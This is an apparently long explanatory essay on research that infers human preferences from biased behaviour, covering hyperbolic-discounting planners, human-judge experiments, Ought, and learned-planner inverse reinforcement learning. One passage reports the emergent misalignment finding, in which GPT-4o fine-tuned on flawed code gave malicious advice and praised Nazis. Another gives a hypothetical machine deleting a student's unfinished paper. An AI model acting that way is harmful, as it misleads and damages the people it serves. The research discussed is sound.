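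Evans led the writing of the book. Daniel Filan contributed a good deal while working as his research assistant, and John Salvatier, a professional software engineer, worked on the library, especially its visualisations. Stuhlmüller planned to teach from the book that August at a summer school run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

Readers have kept using the book for longer than researchers who build systems have. MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines recommends it alongside cognitive science textbooks in *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a page of teaching materials, and StampyAI, a project that collects writing on AI alignment, has included its chapters in a public dataset. The book's source code was still being maintained in June 2026. However, *My WebPPL page*, a user's collection of programs, warns that the WebPPL language hasn't been updated for a while and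 needs an old version of the software that runs it.

### From preferences to considered judgments

The project was already changing direction when Kumar described it in September 2016. Evans, Stuhlmüller and David Krueger had started work on "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals". They wanted a machine to predict what a person would conclude after long deliberation, and to learn this mostly from quick reactions, because careful judgments are expensive to collect.

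The earlier papers modelled people's biases to try to infer their underlying preferences. The new project instead asked people to think for longer and treated their answers as the target. A smoker who wants to quit could say so, and researchers would not need a theory of why the person keeps smoking. The approach still includes a simple model of mistakes, which assumes that people's errors shrink as they deliberate.

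Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried this with 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some judgments were rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others were about whether a politician's statement was true. For an estimate, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it during the next minute and again during three more minutes. The researchers first tried Mechanical Turk, but struggled to find payments that would discourage workers from looking up the answers or always entering 50%, so they turned to volunteers who wanted to improve their own judgment.

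The authors say plainly that the dataset was disappointing. Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had expected, and they couldn't separate differences between people from noise. The algorithm with the lowest error on the estimates ignored both who was answering and the question's content. Its mean squared error was 0.098, against 0.138 for always guessing 50%. On the political statements it was only slightly better than guessing 50% (0.123 against 0.137). The result gave the project little to build on, but it doesn't show that longer thought fails to reduce error, because four minutes is a short time for deliberation. The acknowledgements credit FLI's 2015 grant, which was awarded for inferring values from behaviour, although the study it paid for did not do this.

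Stuhlmüller took the new direction further at Ought, a non-profit he had founded to use machine learning to help people think. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project with "distillation and amplification". Amplification means giving a person enough help to reach better judgments than they could alone, and distillation means training a fast system to predict those judgments. The foundation Open Philanthropy granted Ought $525,000 in May 2018. Its *Ought — General Support (2018)* explains that staff relied on the judgment of Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to the foundation who also gave money himself, and counts Ought's affiliation with Goodman as a minor point in Ought's favour. Two more grants, in 2019 and 2020, brought the foundation's total to about $3.1 million, nearly fourteen times FLI's grant to Evans.

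Much of Ought's research concerned factored cognition, breaking a hard question into pieces that different people or machines can answer separately. The experiments again used human participants. In 2020 Evans and Ben Goldhaber published results on solving mathematics problems in relay teams, and Evans and Ought's staff published results on evaluating arguments one step at a time.

### Where they are in 2026

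In September 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, and most of its staff moved there. The board that decided on the sale consisted of Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Ought (2023) expected to do very little itself for the next few years. Elicit's *Our team* lists Stuhlmüller as co-founder and chief executive. In a profile for the Foresight Institute, he says the company now focuses on helping life science researchers synthesise evidence.

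Evans directs Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the psychology of language models. Its best-known finding is emergent misalignment, which he described in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. His team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws, and it then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in unrelated conversations. The effect vanished when they removed the flaws from the training code, and mostly vanished when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for instance for a computer security class. These controls follow the same logic as the second group in the infant experiments.

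Filan now helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Salvatier works independently, according to Evans's website, *Owain Evans*. Filan also hosts a podcast, on which he interviewed Evans, his former employer, about the psychology of language models (Filan, 2025).

Goodman is a professor of psychology and computer science at Stanford and one of the five founders of Humans&, as reported in eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*. The company raised $480 million in its first funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026).

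Griffiths entered AI safety through the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell launched at Berkeley in August 2016 with $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, to be spent over five years. Open Philanthropy named Griffiths among the co-investigators and collaborators, alongside the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Russell had cited none of the infant studies in his 1998 paper, but he included Griffiths, a cognitive scientist, on the center's founding team. Griffiths has since moved to Princeton, where he is in the departments of psychology and computer science. Evans visited the center in 2019 and remains an affiliate.

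Long Ouyang went from psychology at Stanford to OpenAI, where he was first author of *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written answers and on people's rankings of the model's own answers. People preferred the output of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The bibliography *Long Ouyang* lists five papers on human feedback and related methods from 2020 to 2022 but nothing later, and it is unclear where he works now.

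### What carried over

Cognitive scientists moved into AI safety more clearly than their methods did, but their careers are weak evidence of intellectual influence. InstructGPT is the hardest case for claiming such influence. A psychologist led the paper, but its method uses the two-option Boltzmann rule to interpret rankings and does not model what the rankers believe or where they tend to go wrong. Christiano, a co-author, had already trained agents on human comparisons in 2017. OpenAI might well have built much the same system without anyone from cognitive science.

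Experiments with people continued in AI safety, but their role changed. In the maze studies, researchers built models to explain human judgments. For InstructGPT, people supplied training data and then chose the answers they preferred. Those choices test whether people like the output, not whether the system accurately models what they want. Truthful AI runs its experiments on language models. Evans, Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton built TruthfulQA to test whether models repeat common misconceptions, and found that larger models did worse. Models that learned by imitating people had also learned their systematic mistakes.

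The inference methods carried over least. Computer scientists already had Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann rule, so the cognitive scientists could add only a convenient way to write a biased planner as a program and invert it. Evans's list of papers has nothing on inferring preferences from behaviour after the 2017 essay. The main exception is Tan Zhi-Xuan, who worked with Tenenbaum at MIT, is now at the National University of Singapore, and has kept developing inverse planning with AI alignment in mind.

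## The case for writing known biases into the model

Psychologists and economists had already described many ways people's decisions go wrong. People give in to temptation, plan only a few steps ahead, forget things, and mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman therefore argued that researchers should write planners as programs with these biases built in, and then infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from the same behaviour.

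The case for modelling biases depends on people's errors being predictable. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* discusses a smoker, here called Fred, who wants to quit, has tried several times and knows what smoking does to his health. Random noise is a poor explanation for his smoking, because anyone who acted randomly enough to smoke every day by accident would behave erratically in other matters too. False beliefs are not a much better explanation. Fred would have to believe briefly that smoking is worthwhile and change his mind after each cigarette, but people revise their beliefs when they observe something, and a craving is not evidence about the world. The remaining possibility is that his planning is flawed.

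The observer doesn't have to know beforehand whether a person has a given bias. The prior can include both biased and unbiased planners, so the observer can infer from consistent behaviour that a person probably lacks the bias. In the slides for their conference talk, Evans and colleagues describe the aim as inferring biases "(or lack thereof)" along with preferences. They suggest watching people rather than asking them because people act on preferences they couldn't put into numbers, for example when they drive or plan a holiday in detail. They hoped that the method, if it worked, could also help people overcome their biases.

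### The 2016 model, step by step

The 2016 paper models two kinds of error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A simulated person walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives a reward on arrival and a second reward one step later, so the model can represent tempting food, which is pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards.

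The ordinary Q-value of an action depends on the state and the action. Evans and colleagues replace it with an expected utility that also depends on a delay d, the number of steps between now and the moment when the person would take the action:

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + average of EU(s′,a′,d+1)

Here U(s,a) is the reward, written R(s,a) above. The average is over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ the person expects to take there. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with EU in place of Q. An action taken now has a delay of 0, and each step into the imagined future adds 1.

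Suppose k = 1, and ignore noise and the effort of walking. The walker starts three steps from a donut shop and five steps from the cafe, and the direct path to the cafe passes the donut shop's door. A donut gives 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, while the cafe gives 5 on arrival and 10 one step later. Without discounting, the donut is worth 0 in total and the cafe 15.

| Position of the walker | Value of the donut shop | Value of the cafe |
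|---|---|---|
| At the start (delays 3 and 5) | 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50 | 5/6 + 10/7 = 2.26 |
| One step before the door (delays 1 and 3) | 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 | 5/4 + 10/5 = 3.25 |
| At the door (delays 0 and 2) | 10/1 − 10/2 = 5.00 | 5/3 + 10/4 = 4.17 |

The walker prefers the cafe at the start and still prefers it one step before the donut shop's door. At the door, the preference reverses because the donut's reward is immediate while its after-effect is still one step away.

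What the walker does depends on whether they foresee this change of mind. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguished two types of agent in 1999. A naive agent expects to rank the options later as they do now, so in the example they set out for the cafe by the direct path and end up eating a donut. A sophisticated agent foresees that the direct path leads to a donut, which is worth only 0.50 when judged from the start. If a detour avoids the shop and reaches the cafe at delay 7, it is worth 5/8 + 10/9 = 1.74, so the sophisticated agent takes it.

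In the equations, the two types differ only in how they imagine the next action a′. The naive agent imagines choosing it with delay d + 1, as if the donut will look no more tempting at the door than it does from the start. The sophisticated agent imagines choosing it with delay 0, which is what the delay will be by then. Written as a program, the whole planner is two short functions that call each other, and the difference between the types is a single line. In outline:

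```
choose(state, delay):
    draw an action, with weight exp(α × worth(state, action, delay))

worth(state, action, delay):
    if the walk is over, return 0
    reward = U(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
    next = the state that follows
    plan = choose(next, delay + 1)     # naive agent
    plan = choose(next, 0)             # sophisticated agent: use this line instead
    return reward + average of worth(next, plan, delay + 1)
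```

To find the person's actual choice, the observer runs "choose" with a delay of 0. Someone who prefers another discount curve can change the line that computes the reward. According to the textbook, any smooth curve other than the exponential produces reversals, so the general pattern of behaviour does not depend on the hyperbola being exactly right.

To represent mistaken beliefs, the model gives the person a belief state p(s), as in a POMDP, which changes after each observation o:

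p(s|o) ∝ p(s) × p(o|s)

The expected utility then also averages over the states the person considers possible. Suppose the noodle shop has closed, but the person is fairly sure it is open. They may walk there first, find it shut and carry on to the cafe. In the 2016 paper's neighbourhood, this path is the same as the detour that avoids the donuts, so an observer who sees it has to consider both explanations.

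A complete agent in this model is a list of five things, which Evans and colleagues write as

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

These are the person's initial beliefs, their utilities, their type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), their impatience and their noise parameter. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each such agent after the observer has seen some actions:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

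Evans and colleagues use a uniform prior P(θ) over a limited range for each parameter. The computer then enumerates the possibilities by dividing each range into a grid of values, running the planner for every combination, and weighting each combination by the probability that an agent with those values would have taken the observed actions. The computation becomes slow as the number of parameters grows.

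A small version of this can be done by hand. This version adds a second branch of the donut shop, two steps from the start in another direction. The observer knows the donut's rewards, but not k or the cafe's later reward, which was 10 in the earlier example. The table shows where a naive agent without noise would end up.

| Impatience | Later reward of the cafe: 1 | Later reward: 10 | Later reward: 20 |
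|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | cafe | cafe | cafe |
| k = 0.5 | farther donut shop | cafe | cafe |
| k = 1 | farther donut shop | farther donut shop | cafe |
| k = 2 | nearer donut shop | farther donut shop | farther donut shop |

Suppose the observer sees the person eat at the farther donut shop. Five of the twelve combinations produce that walk, and if they were equally probable before, each now has a probability of one fifth. The observer still can't tell whether the person is mildly impatient and mildly fond of the cafe, or very impatient and very fond of it. Evans and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off between utility and discount rate when they applied their full model to the detour. But in all five combinations, k is above zero and the cafe is worth more in total than the donut. Someone who liked donuts best would have gone to the nearer shop, and a patient person who liked the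 cafe best would have reached the cafe.

The best argument for the approach is that it lets an observer learn from a walk that makes no sense under either preference. An observer who knows about temptation can infer from such a walk that the person would rather have reached the cafe, while one who allows only for random noise learns little. A detour can be even more informative, because with k = 1 a sophisticated agent takes it only if the cafe's later reward is between about 1.9 and 13.3. Below that range the nearer donut shop is the better choice, and above it the agent can walk past the donuts without giving in.

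### Three experiments with human judges

Evans and colleagues then asked whether people draw the same conclusions as the model. In the first experiment, 120 people were told that the walker knew the neighbourhood and were shown two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. One group then saw the naive walk and the other saw the detour. Both groups rated four explanations from 1 to 3, which the researchers had taken from the most common written answers in a pilot study. People rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive walk and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. The alternatives were that the walker wanted variety, or simply liked donuts or a long walk. The results show that people accept temptation as an explanation when someone offers it, but the set-up left few plausible alternatives because it ruled out ignorance and supplied evidence that the walker preferred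 the cafe.

In the second experiment, the participants saw no earlier walks, and nobody told them that the walker was well informed. Thirty-one people explained the naive walk in their own words, and forty explained the detour, this time with the noodle shop closed. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories and matched each to a property of the model. For example, "falsely believes the noodle shop is open" became a probability above 0.85 that it was open. They scored each property by how probable the walk would be if the property held. For each walk, the model's top three explanations matched the participants' top three. A random guess would pick the right three of the four categories a quarter of the time, so this is modest support.

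In the second experiment, false beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than time inconsistency as explanations. Evans and colleagues explain that time inconsistency produces these walks only for a narrow range of utilities, so most naive or sophisticated agents would have gone elsewhere. The small table above also suggests this. An observer who knows nothing else about the walker should therefore suspect a false belief or an unusual preference first.

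The third experiment tests the central claim most directly, that an observer can correctly infer that someone prefers what they choose less often. Fifty people saw the same person choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and judged which the person preferred. The person took the detour on the trip to the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, and this figure rose when the researchers changed the prior to make high noise less likely. A model without time inconsistency favoured the donut shop and could account for the cafe trip only as noise. Of the fifty people, 54% judged that the person preferred the cafe.

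Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of ±7 points around the 54%. If each person gave one answer, this is too narrow. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/50), or 0.07, so ±7 points is one standard error and the 95% interval is about ±14. Of the 50 people, 27 chose the cafe and 23 the donut shop. This result is compatible with both the model's 59% and people choosing at random between the two. Evans and colleagues say that the majority agreed with the model, which is true of this sample but weak evidence about people in general.

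The experiment does count against the simple Boltzmann calculation with α = 1. After two donut visits and one cafe visit, that calculation gave a probability of only 0.27 that the person prefers the cafe, well below the interval. Even this comparison assumes that people's answers split in proportion to their beliefs. If all fifty people had held exactly the model's probabilities and each had named the likelier preference, all fifty would have said the cafe.

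A larger difficulty, already raised about such studies, is that agreement with onlookers doesn't show an inference to be right. Evans and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that people are expert at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar settings. That is plausible for food and temptation, since most people have watched friends (and themselves) break a diet. But they also list two priorities for further work: more realistic settings, and an alternative to using human inferences as the standard. The alternative is most needed in the cases they most want to reach, where they describe human values as "complex and nuanced", because onlookers are less likely to be reliable there than they are about food.

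### Planners with limited foresight

The same team had already applied the method to other failings in their 2015 workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. According to Kumar, the paper added greedy and myopic planners, planners that rely on Monte Carlo simulation, and a case of procrastination. These planners are mostly meant to represent limits on thinking. The textbook distinguishes such limits, which any agent with finite time and memory would reach on a large enough problem, from biases such as time inconsistency, which a computer could easily avoid. Its authors don't assume that science has firmly established this distinction, since many people think biases are themselves shortcuts that save effort.

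A greedy planner acts as though time will run out after a set number of steps. This changes how an observer should read a reluctance to try new things. In an example from the textbook, someone repeatedly chooses between chocolate and an unknown option. The unknown option always gives champagne, with probability 0.3, or always gives nothing. Champagne is worth 20 to them. Let c be the value of chocolate and n the number of choices left. The person can try the unknown option once, then stay with it if it gives champagne and go back to chocolate if it doesn't. This is worth

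0.3 × 20n + 0.7 × (n − 1)c

while always taking chocolate is worth nc. For chocolate worth less than champagne, sticking with it is therefore the better plan if c is greater than 6n/(0.3n + 0.7). With ten choices left this limit is about 16.2, and with one choice left it is 6. If a far-sighted person with ten choices left takes the chocolate, an observer can infer that it is worth more than 16.2 to them. A greedy person who looks only one step ahead would take it at any value above 6. The textbook's model allows for both kinds of planner, and so infers a lower value for chocolate than a model that assumes optimal planning. The gap widens as the number of choices grows.

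The workshop paper defines a myopic planner as someone who counts all future rewards but expects to stop learning after a set number of steps. Suppose a visitor to a foreign city knows that a great restaurant and a bad one stand side by side a few streets away, but not which is which. An optimal planner would walk over and look inside both. A myopic planner whose limit is shorter than the walk expects to be unable to tell them apart on arrival, and so may settle for a decent restaurant they already know. An observer who didn't account for this myopia could easily overestimate how much the visitor likes the familiar restaurant. There is some evidence that people behave this way. The textbook cites a laboratory study in which myopic learning fitted people's choices between simple gambling machines well.

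A Monte Carlo planner simulates a random sample of possible futures and picks the action with the best average result. Its plans are close to optimal when it samples many futures but can be very poor when it samples only a few.

Greedy and myopic planners require few changes to the model, because it already includes the delay d. Greedy planners ignore rewards beyond a certain delay, and myopic planners ignore observations beyond it. The textbook adds this cutoff to the list θ and infers it along with everything else.

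Evans's 2017 slides, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, sum up the results of both papers. In some simple decision problems, ordinary IRL can be arbitrarily wrong about a biased agent's preferences, while a version that allows for the bias can recover them. The examples are procrastination, temptation and the choice between exploring and sticking with what one knows. These results concern simulated agents whose biases were among those the observer considered. They therefore show that the inference works in these problems if the researcher has written in the right bias, but not that researchers know which biases people have.

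More recently, Jacob et al. (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, tested a related idea on human data by inferring how much computation an agent puts into a decision. The three tasks were inferring goals from routes, inferring what speakers mean from what they say, and predicting moves in human chess games. Their models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with player skill and task difficulty. The chess result is better evidence than agreement with onlookers, because it comes from moves that players actually made. It is still indirect evidence about values. Nearly all chess players want to win, so the task tests the model of their planning and can reveal little about their preferences.

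### Other biases researchers have written in

Other researchers have applied the same strategy to different errors. *Robust Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with sparse behavior noise* (2014), by Zheng, Liu and Ni, assumes that a demonstrator usually acts well but makes occasional mistakes, which the observer can identify and discount. *Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning via coherent risk models* allows for people who give bad outcomes more weight than their probability justifies. *Where do you think you're going?* deals with people who misunderstand how their actions affect the world, such as a driver who misjudges how sharply a car turns. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses the related problem of separating people's goals from their beliefs.

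Temptation can be modelled in more than one way. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* describes a person as a conflict between two systems that have different utilities, discount the future differently, or both. Many earlier models of this kind assumed that the impulsive system cares only about immediate rewards, but in this one it can also look ahead. Both this model and the hyperbolic discounting model of Evans and colleagues can explain why someone plans to eat salad and then eats a donut, but they attribute different preferences to the person. Hyperbolic discounting involves one set of utilities, weighted unevenly over time. With two systems there may be two sets, and the observer has to decide which utilities count.

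### Deciding what counts as a bias

Psychology can tell researchers how people behave without settling why, and several mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. Take a perfectly patient person who can only guess how good future events will be. The true values vary around an average of zero with variance w, and the error in the person's guesses has a variance that grows with the delay, vt. The best estimate then shrinks each guess by the factor

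w/(w + vt) = 1/(1 + (v/w)t)

This is the hyperbolic discount formula, with k = v/w. On average, the person will choose as if impatient, although they care about next year as much as about today. A researcher who wrote impatience into the planner would predict this person's choices fairly well but misunderstand their cause. Better information would change this person's choices, but not those of someone who is simply impatient.

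Evans and colleagues also have to decide what counts as a person's preference. They choose the undiscounted utilities, so the walker in the first example "really" prefers the cafe by 15 to 0. At the door, however, the same walker values the donut at 5 and the cafe at 4.17, and nothing in the walk shows that this later judgment is the mistaken one. Most people would probably side with Evans and colleagues, especially about smoking, but the researcher is making that judgment rather than inferring it from the data. *Model of human (ir)rationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, openly accepts that people's own definition determines what counts as a bias and what counts as a preference, and concludes that the model should be one people can understand.

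*What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a more practical objection. It describes an attempt to construct toy examples of agents with preferences and biases, which turned up many methods, none of which seemed universal. The post's explanation is that the word "bias" covers mathematical objects of very different types. Among the models in this section, for example, hyperbolic discounting changes the weights on rewards, a false belief changes a probability distribution, and a myopic planner leaves out future observations. A new bias may therefore require a change to a different part of the planner, and there is no general form that covers all biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper on irrational agents likewise observes that earlier approaches dealt with specific human shortcomings, while the general problem of an agent whose rationality is unknown had received little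 attention.

Even writing the correct bias into the model may not be enough to recover what a person wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for agents that do not discount exponentially, including hyperbolic discounters, IRL generally cannot infer enough about their rewards to identify the right optimal policy. This is consistent with Evans's claim that recovery is possible in some problems, but it means that those problems don't represent the general case. Evans and colleagues handle the ambiguity honestly by keeping all the explanations that fit, as with the five combinations in the small table. A machine that has to act for the person would still need other evidence, or a well-chosen prior, to decide between them.

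The list of modelled biases is also still short. The textbook includes forgetting, arithmetic mistakes and loss aversion among people's systematic errors, but its chapters on biased agents present planners only for time inconsistency and limited foresight.

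## The case for learning biases from data

Researchers who write biases into a model can correct only for the errors they have thought of. Shah and colleagues argued in 2019 that nobody knows all of people's biases in advance, and that a wrong guess can do a lot of harm. In their example, a student underestimates how long a paper will take. An observer who knows about hyperbolic discounting but not about the planning fallacy might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that acted on this conclusion could delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again. Shah and colleagues proposed to learn both the rewards and the planner, with whatever biases it contains, from people's behaviour.

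In a December 2020 interview with Filan, Shah said he had started the work because he expected a superintelligent system to maximise some utility function, a view he no longer held. IRL had seemed to him the natural way to find the right function, and human bias the obvious obstacle. The idea was to "throw deep learning at the problem" and see whether it worked.

### What the observer still has to assume

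Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can explain any behaviour if nothing restricts the planner, so some assumptions are unavoidable. Shah and colleagues tried to find out how few assumptions would be enough.

They assume throughout that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Someone who underestimates the time needed for one paper will probably do so for the next, so an observer who sees many tasks with different rewards can look for what stays the same. The code therefore uses one neural network for all the tasks. Shah admitted to Filan that the assumption is hard to state formally, since a single planner could still contain a separate rule for every maze. The assumption helps only if the planner is also fairly simple, and neural networks tend to find simple solutions. The authors call the assumption strong, because people probably have different rules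 of thumb for different kinds of task.

A constant planner still leaves one serious ambiguity. A person who loves the cafe and plans perfectly walks to it, and so does a person who hates it and always chooses the worst possible action. Shah and colleagues tried two ways of ruling out the second explanation:

- **Known rewards.** The observer knows what the demonstrator wanted in some of the tasks, and can learn from those how the demonstrator plans.
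- **Near-optimality.** The observer assumes that the demonstrator plans fairly well, starts from a perfect planner, and changes it to fit the behaviour.

It may seem unrealistic to know exactly what someone wants, but Filan suggested an experiment that might make this possible by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so by expected utility theory they are worth exactly twice as much as one. However, this holds only for people who weigh probabilities correctly, and misjudging probabilities is one of the biases an observer would want to learn about.

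### How the network learns a planner

Shah and colleagues needed a planner that a computer could adjust gradually, so they used a value iteration network, a neural network that imitates value iteration. Value iteration is a standard algorithm for solving MDPs. It starts by giving every state a value of zero, then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. On the street with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the first round gives the cafe a value of 1, the second gives the corner a discounted share of that value, and the third gives home a smaller share.

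When value iteration runs on a grid, each square's new value depends only on its own reward and the values of nearby squares, and the calculation is the same everywhere. Image-recognition networks do local calculations of this kind, called convolutions. A value iteration network stacks several rounds of them and, after each round, keeps the value of the best action at every square. It learns how much weight to give each neighbouring square. These weights take the place of the transition probabilities, so they can also represent some biases. If the network gives too much weight to the square a person is aiming for, it plans like someone who underestimates the risk of slipping.

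The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and returns a probability for each action on each square. The computer compares these probabilities with what the demonstrator does. It can calculate how a small change to any number in the network would affect the mismatch, and it makes the changes that reduce it, a procedure called gradient descent. The same procedure works on the rewards, so there are three training operations:

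- Train-Planner keeps the rewards fixed and adjusts the network's weights.
- Train-Reward keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the rewards.
- Train-Jointly adjusts both at once.

The known-rewards algorithm combines them as follows:

1. Run Train-Planner on the tasks with known rewards, so that the weights absorb the demonstrator's biases.
2. Freeze the weights and run Train-Reward on the remaining tasks.

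The optimal-start algorithm needs no known rewards:

1. Generate random gridworlds with random rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each.
2. Run Train-Planner on these policies, so that the network imitates a perfect planner.
3. Freeze the weights and run Train-Reward on the demonstrator's behaviour, to get a first estimate of the rewards.
4. Run Train-Jointly from this starting point.

Nothing in the last step explicitly keeps the planner close to optimal. The method relies on gradient descent ending near where it began. Filan objected that the strength of this effect depends on incidental settings, such as training time, and suggested a penalty for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah agreed that a penalty would be easier to control. He had relied on the starting point because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

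### Results on twelve simulated demonstrators

The tests used random 14-by-14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. An agent could stay put or move in four directions, and any move could fail and carry the agent sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal planner, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a myopic planner, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would succeed. They simulated each kind without noise and with Boltzmann noise.

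The observer had 8,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator. Each was a complete policy for one gridworld, with an action (or a probability for each action) for every open square, which is far more data than anyone could record from a real person. The known-rewards algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 of them and inferred rewards for the other 1,000. The score for an inferred reward function was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner earned by pursuing it. The results are averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

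They compared the two algorithms with observers that assume an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. These observers used the same kind of network, trained on simulated agents of the assumed type, so that all the methods had the same approximation errors. Another observer assumed an optimal demonstrator but used an almost exact version of value iteration instead of the network. The table gives the average percentage of the maximum reward. The noisy and noise-free averages were calculated from the paper's results for each demonstrator.

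| Observer's method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn both jointly from an optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learn both jointly without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assume an optimal demonstrator, with exact planning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

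On average, both learning algorithms did better than either fixed assumption, but not mainly because they learned systematic biases. Each fixed assumption did well on one half of the demonstrators and badly on the other. An observer who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and chose the better assumption for that case, would average 85.7%. The optimal-start algorithm beat that by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of its advantage came from adapting to whether the demonstrator was noisy.

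The results for noisy hyperbolic discounters are better evidence of bias learning. The known-rewards algorithm earned 98.5% with the naive type and 98.8% with the sophisticated type, while the better fixed assumption earned 77.3% and 74.5%. On the other ten demonstrators, however, it did slightly worse than the optimal-start algorithm (87.7% against 88.4%). Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more. The authors suggest that the optimal-start algorithm benefits from assuming that demonstrators are near-optimal, as most of them were.

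Shah explained that these percentages depend mostly on finding the single best square in each gridworld, and only partly on knowing about smaller rewards along the way. An observer could therefore get most of the demonstrator's reward function wrong and still score well.

### The cost of approximate planning

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases helps, but that the loss from using a neural network as the planner "dwarfs" the benefit. Their evidence comes from noise-free optimal demonstrators, for which exact planning earned 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for the known-rewards algorithm and, according to the paper's text, 86.2% for the optimal-start algorithm. The 86.2% appears to be a slip. In the paper's full results, that is the figure for a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in alternation. The algorithm they describe trains them jointly and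 earned 88.5%.

The conclusion is too strong for the data. On optimal demonstrators, the two algorithms lose 11.2 and 9.6 points by using the network. Averaged over all the demonstrators, they gain 9.8 and 6.7 points over the Boltzmann assumption, and about 20 over the assumption of optimality. The losses are somewhat larger than the gains over the Boltzmann assumption, but they do not dwarf them. Exact planning also fails badly when its assumption is wrong. It earned only 8.7% on Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and 71.9% on average, well below both learning algorithms. An observer would do better with exact planning only if they had good reason to think that the demonstrator's choices contained little random noise.

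The experiment did not test an exact planner that assumes Boltzmann noise, which is the comparison that would settle the matter. Shah told Filan that such a planner would do better than the network trained on Boltzmann data, which seems likely. On noise-free demonstrators, exact planning raised the score of the method that assumes optimality by about nine percentage points. A similar improvement would raise the score of the method that assumes Boltzmann noise from 79.7% to about 89%, level with the known-rewards algorithm. That would support the authors' more modest advice to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

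### Good predictions from the wrong rewards

Joint training without an optimal start earned almost no reward, as one would expect given the ambiguity between good and bad planners. Oddly, it scored 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators. This suggests that training barely changed the rewards and that almost all the learning happened in the planner, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

That version was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action. For the noise-free optimal demonstrator, the results were:

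| Method | Actions predicted | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training without an optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint training from an optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planning | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Of the four methods, the best predictor earned the least reward and the worst predictor earned the most. This is partly because a square often has several equally good actions, so a method can model the demonstrator perfectly and still predict the wrong one. But that can't explain the top row. A planner and a reward function can fit each other well enough to predict what someone will do in a new maze, even when the reward function on its own is useless as a guide to what they want. With real people, whose true rewards are unknown, researchers would probably have judged the methods by their predictions and chosen the one that earned the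 least reward.

### Estimating people's limits when their goals are known

Later researchers have mostly learned less at once, by specifying the general form of a human limitation and estimating its strength from behaviour. Some also let that strength vary with the situation. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for instance, drops the assumption of a constant planner. It describes a robot that first watches ordinary demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to features of the task they may have neglected and asks for more demonstrations. Its model uses the same reward function for both sets of demonstrations but lets the reliability for each feature differ between them. Horter and colleagues object that methods which adjust reliability for a whole scenario discount everyone's answers to it, including those of people who avoided the bias.

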